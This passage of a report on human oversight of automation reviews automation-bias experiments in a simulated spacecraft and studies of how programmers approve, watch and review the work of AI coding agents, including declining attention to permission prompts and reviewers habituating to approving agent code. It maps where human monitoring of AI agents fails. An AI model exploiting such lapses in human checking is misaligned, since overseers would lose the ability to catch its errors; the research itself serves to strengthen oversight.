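### Judging a decision after the fault is known

After a missed fault is found, the check that would have caught it looks obvious. In the earlier example of checking finished work, 960 of 1,000 jobs passed a 5-minute check, and 10 of those still contained a fault. Anyone investigating one of these will see that another 5 minutes would probably have prevented 200 minutes of extra work. But the checker couldn't tell those ten jobs from the other 950. A second check on every job that passed would have taken more time than it saved, so stopping after one was the right decision, even though the ten missed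 faults look like negligence afterwards.

Organisations probably overlook bad decisions to stop checking more often than they blame people for reasonable ones, because most skipped checks do no harm and nobody investigates them. To judge a decision fairly, a reviewer needs to see what the person knew when they stopped, but not the outcome. An organisation can remove the outcomes from the records and mix cases that went wrong with similar ones that went well. If reviewers would have stopped at the same point in both, the person whose case went wrong may just have been unlucky.

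Experienced people may need this protection more than beginners. Besnard points out that they get the problems nobody else can handle, often under time pressure and with little chance of recovery if something goes wrong. They may therefore have more failures on their record than a beginner who does only routine work, even if they would do better on the same cases.

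## Having operators check a diagnosis made by a machine

Verifying a machine's diagnosis should take less work than finding the fault. But the diagnosis is usually right, so most checks change nothing, and people may learn to skip them. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in a series of experiments. They worked out beforehand which readings people needed to check for each diagnosis, so they could judge people's checking unusually well.

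### A simulated spacecraft

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two of these experiments. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until one of nine possible faults occurred, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor.

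When a fault occurred, a red light came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair from a menu. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student controlled the affected subsystem by hand. The light turned green if the order was right. Otherwise it stayed red, and the student had to keep controlling the subsystem until a correct repair was complete. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so checking took time from other work.

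A decision aid displayed a diagnosis as soon as the red light came on. One version showed only the diagnosis, another added a list of actions to take, and the most automated version also carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

Each tank level, flow rate and history graph stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for 10 seconds, so the computer could log every reading a student opened. For every fault, the researchers had listed the relevant readings, which helped to check the diagnosis, and a smaller set of necessary readings, which settled whether it was right. The simplest diagnoses needed two readings and others needed three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two interventions in the system, because the readings alone were consistent with two different faults. The researchers measured checking as the share of relevant readings,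 and the share of necessary steps, that a student completed before ordering a repair.

### Fewer readings, but mostly the right ones

In the first experiment, 56 students trained for a day and returned for five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. A quarter of them never had the aid. The others worked without it in the first and last blocks and used one of its three versions in the middle blocks. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

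The aid made diagnosis more accurate. In the first block, the groups identified 81 to 87 percent of faults correctly. With the aid they reached almost 100 percent, while the students without it averaged 91 percent over the same three blocks. Bainbridge's concern that operators would be out of practice when they had to take over proved only partly right. In the last block, students who had used the aid diagnosed faults faster than in the first block and just as accurately. But those whose aid had carried out the repairs had not improved at controlling the system by hand, while the other aided students had.

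Over the three aided blocks, students opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings but still completed about 93.5 percent of the necessary steps. They had learned which readings they could skip. This matches the decision calculation, in which a further reading has no value once the necessary ones have settled the question. A supervisor who counted only total readings would have seen a steady decline and might have blamed carelessness.

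The students checked less completely when checking was harder. They completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest diagnoses, 93.1 percent for those that needed three or four readings, and 91.1 percent for those that also needed interventions. One missing step can leave a diagnosis unsettled, so these averages overstate how often students checked a diagnosis fully. If students had left out steps independently, they would have fully checked the simplest diagnoses 95 percent of the time and the hardest only 69 percent. The true figure for the hardest was probably higher, because most of the omissions came from students with the most automated aid, who opened the necessary readings for the hardest diagnoses but tended to skip the interventions.

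These students also accepted correct diagnoses sooner, after about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other two versions, although all three versions displayed the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students had got used to doing nothing by hand because the aid carried out the repairs. They may also have skipped the interventions because these took time, while one click on the aid's proposal would finish the job.

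An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used much the same task, offers some support for the second explanation. Their most automated aid waited for a fixed period and then acted unless the person vetoed it, so nobody could save time by confirming early. People using this aid spent more time checking than people using a less automated one. But they had also improved a great deal with practice, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

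### Opening a reading without taking it in

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave its first wrong one at the end of the fourth block. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, which researchers call a commission error. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose. The version of the aid made no significant difference.

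The students may still have done better with the aid than without it. If people follow 43 percent of wrong diagnoses and get everything else right, their overall accuracy stays above the unaided 91 percent until the aid is wrong about one time in five. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that people wouldn't become more careful as the aid's errors became more common.

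Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Their errors therefore do not fit the definition of complacency, which is checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires. The standard here was the list of necessary readings, and only the other 7 students had left any out.

Opening the right readings therefore protected students much less than it seems. Eleven students checked the diagnosis completely and still missed the error. Even if all 24 students who rejected the diagnosis had also checked it completely, 11 of 35 complete checks would have failed, so the failure rate was at least 31 percent. A supervisor who searched the log for incomplete checks would have found fewer than half of the students who missed the error.

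While the aid was right, students who would later follow its wrong diagnosis spent as long on each reading as those who would reject it. When the aid was wrong, the students who rejected its diagnosis spent longer on each reading, presumably because they had noticed something odd, while the others kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues concluded that many of these others were still opening readings as they had learned to but no longer paid attention to the contents, which they call "looking-but-not-seeing". The timing alone can't prove this, because someone who noticed a contradiction and immediately dismissed it would also be quick.

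In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Of 88 students, 11 accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped a necessary reading. The other five had opened everything, but four of those could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the necessary readings.

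Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. They may have paid no attention to the reading, seen what they expected to see, or worked out afterwards what the flow must have been. Manzey and colleagues had thought a biased reading of the evidence unlikely in the first experiment, because the students were well trained and the contradiction was plain. Whichever explanation is right, these students spent time on a check that did not protect them from the aid's error. Four people are too few to show how common this is.

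The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The four students don't fit either description, since they consulted the evidence without becoming aware of what it showed. This matters for deciding who is to blame, because the article associates the weak form with negligence, but a log would record that these students had opened everything they were supposed to.

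### The effect of one early failure

The second experiment also tested how experience with an aid changes how people check it. All 88 students used the version that carried out repairs. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Every student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The researchers told everyone to expect five blocks of work, so that nobody could guess which fault would be the last.

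| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure, 9 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. This difference is only just statistically significant, and one more error in the experienced group would have made it non-significant. Among students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had also met one wrong diagnosis at the start checked more thoroughly. They opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, and so missed about a third as many.

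The students also rated their trust in the aid before each block. An early failure cut these ratings sharply, and they took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, though they never reached the other group's level. The students' checking stayed almost complete even as their trust returned. How much operators say they trust an aid may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

Part of the effect may come from students sensibly estimating how often the aid fails. A simple way to estimate a failure rate from a short record is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. After five correct diagnoses, this gives 14 percent for someone who has seen no failure and 25 percent for someone who saw one at the start. After 20 correct diagnoses, the estimates are 4.5 and 8.7 percent. If students had based their checking on such estimates, the two groups should have become more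 alike as correct diagnoses accumulated, but the researchers found no sign of this. Students who had met a wrong diagnosis may have learned something more lasting, such as what it looks like when the readings and the aid disagree.

### Missed alarms don't teach people to check diagnoses

An aid that raises alarms and offers diagnoses can fail by missing a fault or by naming the wrong one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing missed alarms also makes people more careful about diagnoses. They trained 24 students on an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation and excluded one who did not follow instructions. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students. It worked perfectly for the others, but the researchers warned everyone that it might fail. In a 100-minute test afterwards, the aid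 missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

Experiencing missed alarms made students more watchful. They opened about 19 readings a minute while no alarm was on, compared with 14 for students who had only been warned. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 percent of the experienced group failed to notice it in time, compared with 80 percent of the others. By the second missed fault, the group that had only been warned had almost caught up, with 22 percent failing to notice in time, apparently because they had now experienced a real failure themselves.

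None of this improved how they checked diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings, and 74 percent of all students followed the wrong diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. The 60 percent isn't comparable with the 93.5 percent in the later experiment, because the relevant readings here include some that a student could safely skip.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn about the particular function that failed. This can be sensible, since a system with a poor alarm may still diagnose well. But it means that an operator who has dealt with dozens of missed alarms over many years may still be unprepared to catch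 a wrong diagnosis if they have never met one.

This study also gives more support to the ordinary explanation of commission errors, which is that people follow a wrong diagnosis because they check it incompletely. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49 percent. Four fifths of the errors came after an incomplete check. Inattentive looking explained a smaller share of the errors than in the first of the 2012 experiments, where it may have accounted for more than half.

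### How skipping checks could reinforce itself

In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the experiment with 88 students, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) propose how an operator might gradually stop checking. Each correct diagnosis increases the operator's trust, and the operator puts less effort into the next check. If nothing bad happens, the saved effort acts as a reward, so the operator checks even less the time after. A failure reduces trust and makes the operator check more. Reichenbach and colleagues expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success.

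If they are right, a more reliable aid can make people worse at catching its errors. Suppose operators catch 95 percent of wrong diagnoses when the aid is wrong one time in ten, but only 57 percent when it is wrong one time in a hundred. These detection rates are close to the best and worst overall rates in the two 2012 experiments, though neither experiment varied how often the aid was wrong. In 1,000 diagnoses, the more reliable aid would reduce the number of wrong diagnoses from 100 to 10, but the number operators miss would fall only from 5 to about 4.

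The experiments support the effect of failures better than the effect of successes. Trust rose with each block of correct diagnoses, and in the first experiment students opened fewer relevant readings. But the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly over time in either experiment. Nor did students make more errors after 20 correct diagnoses (5 of 44) than after 5 (6 of 44). With so few errors, the experiment could easily have missed an effect, and the counts are compatible with the 15 extra correct diagnoses raising the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. The proposed loop remains a plausible account of what happens over months at work, but these experiments did not demonstrate it.

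### What 20 correct diagnoses can prove

After 20 correct diagnoses in a row, an operator might reasonably feel that the aid has proved itself. But suppose it has a constant probability q of being wrong each time. The chance of 20 correct diagnoses in a row is then (1 − q)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

An operator who has seen only those 20 diagnoses can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 14 percent, or one in seven. Longer records allow stronger conclusions:

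| Correct diagnoses in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

In the earlier example of checking finished work, a 5-minute check was worth making if the probability of a fault was above 3.1 percent. If the same threshold applied to a diagnostic aid, an operator would need to see about 95 correct diagnoses in a row before that record alone could justify dropping the check.

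The operator also has to know that the diagnoses were correct. If the operator's checks catch only 57 percent of errors, then 20 diagnoses that appeared correct are compatible with a failure rate as high as 24 percent. The Berlin students always learned within about a minute whether a diagnosis was correct, because the light either turned green or stayed red, but many operators don't get feedback like this.

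Evidence from elsewhere, such as the manufacturer's tests or other users' records, can justify more confidence than an operator's own experience. The calculation also assumes that the aid's failure rate is the same for every fault. Twenty correct diagnoses of blocked valves are little evidence of how the aid will handle a defective sensor.

### Other laboratories and working professionals

The Berlin experiments come from one research group using one simulation, but wrong advice also misled people in a different process-control simulation in Colorado. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy far more. Everyone had used the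 aid in the same way until it failed, so lost practice at diagnosis can't explain the difference.

Several of the same researchers had already tried to prevent the problem with instructions. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) told some participants to be more engaged and made them feel more accountable. Participants were considerably worse at diagnosing faults when the aid first failed, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. This fits the Berlin results, where the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had all heard that the aid could be wrong.

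People adjust their checking when errors are frequent enough to notice. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that people verified an automated system's recommendations more often when it performed worse. In Schuler's own experiments, people were told how they had done after each trial, and their behaviour moved towards the calculated optimum. They gave up some accuracy in checking to spend more attention on a second task, which improved their overall performance. Users of a very reliable aid see few errors to learn from, so their checking may be poorly adjusted when the first error comes.

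Professionals make these errors too. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tailplane. Pilots made more correct decisions when an aid correctly identified the problem. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, even though the aircraft's movement gave them cues that contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do. In another study, pilots in a simulator looked at the display showing the flight-management system's mode but still made errors about the mode, much like the students who opened a reading without taking it in.

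The Pathologist, a magazine for laboratory doctors, reports a study by Rosbach and colleagues of pathologists working with an AI system. In 7 percent of cases, the pathologists abandoned a correct evaluation after the system gave wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors more severe. The pathologists still performed better overall with the system than without it.

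The pathologists' 7 percent and the Berlin students' 43 percent measure different things. The pathologists had reached their own conclusion before seeing the advice, and the 7 percent counts only those who then changed a correct answer. The Berlin students saw the aid's diagnosis first. The pathologists' lower rate may come from their expertise or from having made up their minds beforehand.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The later experiment with 88 students suggests that training may help more than they concluded. Students who had experienced a real failure of the machine made fewer errors, although 2 of those 44 students still followed the machine the next time it failed.

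Alberdi (2009) argues that complacency is too simple an explanation for errors like these, and that designers who accept it will rely too much on training people to be vigilant. An experienced radar operator may miss a target that a computer tool has failed to highlight, even though the same operator would have seen it without the tool. One possible reason is that the highlights draw the operator's eyes elsewhere, which can happen to someone who is trying hard. Complacency also does not easily explain the errors of the Berlin students who checked everything.

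### From a few hours to a working life

The Berlin students resembled the engineers who might one day run such systems, and their task was more realistic than most laboratory tasks. But they used the aid for a few hours at most, while an operator may use one for years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how this affected the size of their results. The aid also gave each student only one or two wrong diagnoses, so the experiments can't show how people would respond after many failures.

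The error rates also varied widely across the group's experiments with this kind of task. Between about a fifth and three quarters of students followed a wrong diagnosis when they had never seen one before. The experiments differed in the students' training and the details of the simulation, and any of these differences might have affected the rate. A designer can conclude that the problem is common, but needs to measure the rate for their own system.

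The students had little to lose by being wrong. They received €70 for completing the study, and a wrong repair order wasted little more than the minute that the repair took. Suppose a check took 15 of the 21 seconds that students with the most automated aid spent before ordering a repair. Checks that caught every error would still have saved time only if the aid was wrong more than one time in four, and in the first experiment it was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. A student who cared only about time would have done best to accept every diagnosis and see whether the light turned green. Most students checked anyway, presumably because the researchers had asked them to.

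Control-room operators usually have better reasons to check than the students did, because a wrong repair can injure someone or damage the plant. They may also have fewer chances to learn from mistakes, if nothing alerts them when they accept a wrong diagnosis. These differences could make operators more or less careful than the students. The researchers followed the effect of an early failure for only 20 diagnoses, or about two hours, which is too short to show whether one wrong diagnosis during training would still affect an operator's checking a year later.

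## How users of AI agents check as they gain experience

The decision aid in the Berlin experiments gave one diagnosis at a time, and the student accepted or rejected it. An AI agent may read files, run commands and rewrite code for an hour before it stops, so its user also has to decide when to check. Most of the evidence on how people decide this comes from programmers, who took up agents first. Much of it concerns Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

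### Permissions, traces and results

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. Before the agent runs a command, it can ask for permission. The programmer has to predict what the command will do, often from its text alone. Refusing permission can prevent harm that later checks could only discover, but approving every action takes a lot of time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each set off about ten actions. If all 40 actions needed approval and each request took 15 seconds to read, the programmer would spend 10 minutes reading and could do little else in between.

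The programmer could instead let the agent work and watch its trace, a live record of what it reads, runs and changes. The programmer has to keep watching for as long as the agent works, and may see a harmful command only after it has finished.

Programmers can review finished code when they have time, and can run it to see what it does. But some harmful actions don't show in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data and that reading a file can expose a password. Tests the agent writes for its own code are also weak evidence, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. The programmer then has to check the tests as well, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*.

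### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. At the time, the program asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

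Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Those with about 10 sessions did so in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. A turn lasts from the user's prompt until the agent stops.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a supervisor who counted only approvals would wrongly conclude that these users had stopped checking. The rise in interruptions is the best evidence for this explanation, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less.

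But refusing a request also stops the agent, and automatic approval removes those refusals. Anthropic later reported that users refuse 3 percent of permission requests. If a turn contains three requests, someone approving by hand will refuse at least one in about 9 percent of turns. Moving another fifth of sessions to automatic approval would remove refusals from 1.7 percent of all turns, which is less than the 4-point rise in interruptions. With ten requests a turn, it would remove them from 5.3 percent, which is more than that rise. So experienced users may stop the agent more or less often than beginners, depending on how many requests they would have seen per turn if they had approved by hand.

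Turns may also get longer with experience. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, then an experienced user who interrupts 9 percent of turns makes slightly fewer interruptions per action than a beginner.

### Other reasons for the change

Users who reached 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always approve automatically and the other 800 never do. If all of the 200 keep using the program but only 300 of the 800 do, the share of users who approve automatically rises from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their habits. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so the most experienced users were certainly unusual in how often they used the program. Anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more.

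The default settings could explain some of the rise in automatic approval. Everyone started with manual approval, and some people may have wanted automatic approval from the beginning but taken a while to find the setting. The default settings don't explain why interruptions rose.

Better models could also explain the extra approvals, since a user's 750th session comes later than their tenth and may use a newer model. But better models should need fewer interruptions.

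Harder tasks could explain why interruptions rose. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27 percent. If experienced users gave the agent more ambitious work, they may have interrupted more because more went wrong. Better models and harder tasks together could therefore produce both trends, even if no users had become better at monitoring the agent.

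Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. But Claude, the model behind the agent, judged from the records which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. If both the staff member and Claude missed a subtle error, the session would count as a success with few interventions.

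These figures don't measure how many errors went uncaught. In a sample of interruptions from all users, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32 percent figure also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3 percent of turns. Those interruptions could catch up to three quarters of the agent's serious errors if it makes one in 4 percent of turns, but at most 15 percent if it makes one in 20 percent of turns.

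### How much do people watch?

Users may do most of their correcting after the agent has stopped. In *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues analyse almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their records. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, but they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7 percent of turns. The interruption rate was stable over time, though this doesn't show whether individual users changed with experience.

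Interruptions are therefore a poor measure of how much people check. Someone who never watches the trace may still test the result carefully and send it back. Testing afterward works well if the agent's actions are easy to undo, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a customer database.

Even people who can see the whole trace may read only parts of it. Participants interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tended to look for answers to particular questions, without following the trace continuously, and some cared mainly about the outcome. Reading selectively can be efficient, for the same reason that the Berlin students could skip unnecessary readings, but only if people know which questions to ask.

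People also seem to watch for misunderstandings more than for danger. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers in August and September 2026, and 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, selected by 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. A risky or destructive command was selected by 34 percent. Dangerous commands may be rarer, but a user who is watching whether the agent is solving the right problem may not notice one.

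### Knowing the subject and knowing the agent

The number of sessions measures experience with the system, and someone can run 750 sessions without learning much about the subject of the work. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions looked at domain experience separately by having Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never programmed could therefore count as an expert when automating accounts.

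Each prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert, which leaves experts fewer natural points for checking a given amount of work. Even so, 28 to 33 percent of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher reached a success that Claude could confirm, for example from passing tests, compared with 15 percent of sessions by novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the figures were 15 percent for experts and 4 percent for novices.

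This suggests that domain experience helps people direct an agent and recover from its mistakes. The evidence that experts notice more mistakes is weaker, because Claude based its expertise ratings partly on what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so catching several errors would itself make a user look more expert. The study also can't show whether a confirmed success contained a fault that both the tests and the user had missed.

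Beginners may gain the most from using AI agents and also have the most trouble checking the agents' work. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which less experienced programmers reported both the largest gains in productivity and the greatest difficulty reviewing what agents produced.

### Approving one command after another

Anthropic published more detailed figures on permission requests in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most of them by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic was arguing for the automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

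A careful user may still approve most requests. If 97 percent of commands are safe and useful, a perfect checker will approve 97 percent of all commands. Quick approval can also be reasonable. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that reading a request carefully takes 20 seconds and catches 80 percent of harmful ones. Careful reading then saves time only if the damage from a harmful command takes, on average, more than 25,000 seconds (about seven hours) to repair. An overwritten scratch file takes far less time than that to fix and a wiped company database takes far more, so a user who gives both commands the same quick glance is probably checking the second too little.

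Anthropic also tested how many dangerous commands people catch. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

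The low overall rate is worrying, but it may exaggerate the problem in real work, because the testers were using a special test environment and had no files of their own to lose. A tester who noticed the command but assumed it was harmless in that environment would count as having missed it.

The decline during a session is probably partly due to people getting used to clicking "approve". But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. People who skim requests get through more of them, so those who reached 50 requests could have done worse even if nobody's attention had declined. The experiment also covered only one session, so it can't show how people change over months of use.

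Users checked plans much more closely than commands. When Claude presented a plan for approval, they rejected it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for individual permission requests. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, and there are fewer plans to read. Some rejections may come from users who changed their minds or wanted to add something, so the figure doesn't mean that 39 percent of plans were faulty.

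People who are careful with one kind of check may not be careful with another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 programmers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The share was 67 percent among the other programmers, which is too similar to show a difference between the groups.

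Among programmers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who did not know of one. This seems to contradict the Berlin finding that an early failure makes people check more carefully, but the Berlin students had experienced the failure themselves, while many of the programmers may only have heard about a problem. Heavy users may also hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It could still reflect the kind of work they did.

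Programmers who gave agents more independence usually reported approving actions without close review more often, so they did not seem to compensate by reviewing the remaining requests more closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that some may watch the agent instead, as in Anthropic's explanation, but they did not test this.

### Reviewing the finished code

Many software projects require a person to review a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 of these reviews, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. Unlike Anthropic's comparison of users, this study followed the same people over time.

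Reviewers approved 30.1 percent of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while average comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues think this is most likely because reviewers got into the habit of approving and inspected the code less.

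They were not becoming more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. The changes written by agents did not get smaller either, so they were not easier to approve for that reason. But the agents received updates during 2025, and improvements in their code could explain why approval rates rose for agents and not for people. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, so they can't rule this out.

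The number of comments may have fallen partly because reviewers approved more changes, and a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it. If approving reviews contained no comments and all others averaged 1.4, the rise in approvals alone would reduce the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues found. Approving reviews must contain some comments, so this overstates the effect, but the higher approval rate could still explain much of the fall. In that case, the fall would add only weak evidence that people were reading less carefully.

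Review times are even harder to interpret. The median time from when a change was submitted to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time the change spent waiting, so a reviewer who took longer to respond may still have spent less time reading the code.

Researchers can't tell whether reviewers were missing more faults unless they know which changes were faulty. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment designed for this, in which participants asked a coding agent to write short Python functions. Some of the agent's answers were correct, some had a blatant fault that made the supplied checks fail, and others passed the checks but had a silent fault that broke a less obvious requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, try their own inputs and question the agent before moving on.

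*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not expose those defects. Testing a function with ten ordinary inputs may reveal less than testing it with one unusual input.

Experienced users know about this danger. Of 21 programmers surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), nearly all with at least eight years' experience, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, though this doesn't show that experienced users catch more of these bugs.

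Some faults do get past users. Baumann and colleagues used an automatic scanner to look for security weaknesses in code that users had accepted. When the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code, users accepted 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it themselves. Users pushed back about as often in both cases, so frequent corrections don't guarantee that anyone has looked for security problems. The projects may have differed in other ways, and the scanner raises false alarms and misses some faults. The comparison also doesn't separate new users from experienced ones, so we can't tell from it whether practice makes people better or worse at catching these weaknesses.

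### What people say about checking

Surveys are more reassuring than some of these records. In Pyae's *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), about 67 percent of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, said they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it. People who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say this, though the survey measured trust and checking with one question each and could have missed a weak link.

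People may describe their checking accurately and still catch few errors, for example if they only reread the agent's answer. They may also overstate how often they check, either because they remember the times they checked more easily than the times they didn't, or because they want to sound responsible.

Other people say they wouldn't check. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), Islam, Sami and colleagues had 63 people briefly try a system that helps researchers find and summarise earlier studies. The system stops at several points and waits for the user to make a decision. Afterwards, 22 participants (35 percent) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

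A compulsory checkpoint can therefore make people click without reading. But Islam and colleagues recorded what people said they would do, not whether they went on to check. Some of the 22 might be more careful with a review under their own name, and some of the other 41 might approve summaries unread close to a deadline.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the programmers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. That can be sensible for a temporary script, but it is risky for code that handles payments.

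### When earlier reliance weakens later checking

A user who checks an agent less because it has been reliable may still be able to spot a clear mistake. It would be more serious if relying on an AI system made people worse at noticing mistakes. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, studied this by comparing chatbots that gave people instructions, answers, or both.

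In a later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola reports that people came to rely more on chatbot assistance that gave direct answers. When the chatbot then gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. Its earlier success could therefore have made its later failures more harmful.

An experimenter can choose which kind of help people receive, but how much people rely on it depends partly on the people themselves. Those who were less careful from the start may have relied more on the answers and also missed more errors, which would link reliance to missed errors without any loss of ability. The Berlin experiments found no clear increase in errors after a longer run of correct diagnoses, but their students had learned to diagnose faults without the aid. People who receive only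 answers get little practice at working them out. If that difference matters, programmers who let an agent write nearly all their code may become less able to check it, even as they gain experience with the agent.

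## Choosing what people check and making each check cheaper

Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single commands, and probably few of them had worked out whether they were checking the right things. An organisation can decide in advance what the people who oversee its automated systems should check. It needs the same estimates used to decide whether a single check is worth making, but it needs them for every kind of output, because a minute spent reviewing one output can't be spent on another.

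### Dividing up the reviewers' time

The procedure has five steps:

1. List everything the system produces, and sort it into classes that do similar harm when wrong and take a similar time to check.
2. For each class, estimate the error rate, the loss from a missed error, the time a check takes and the detection rate.
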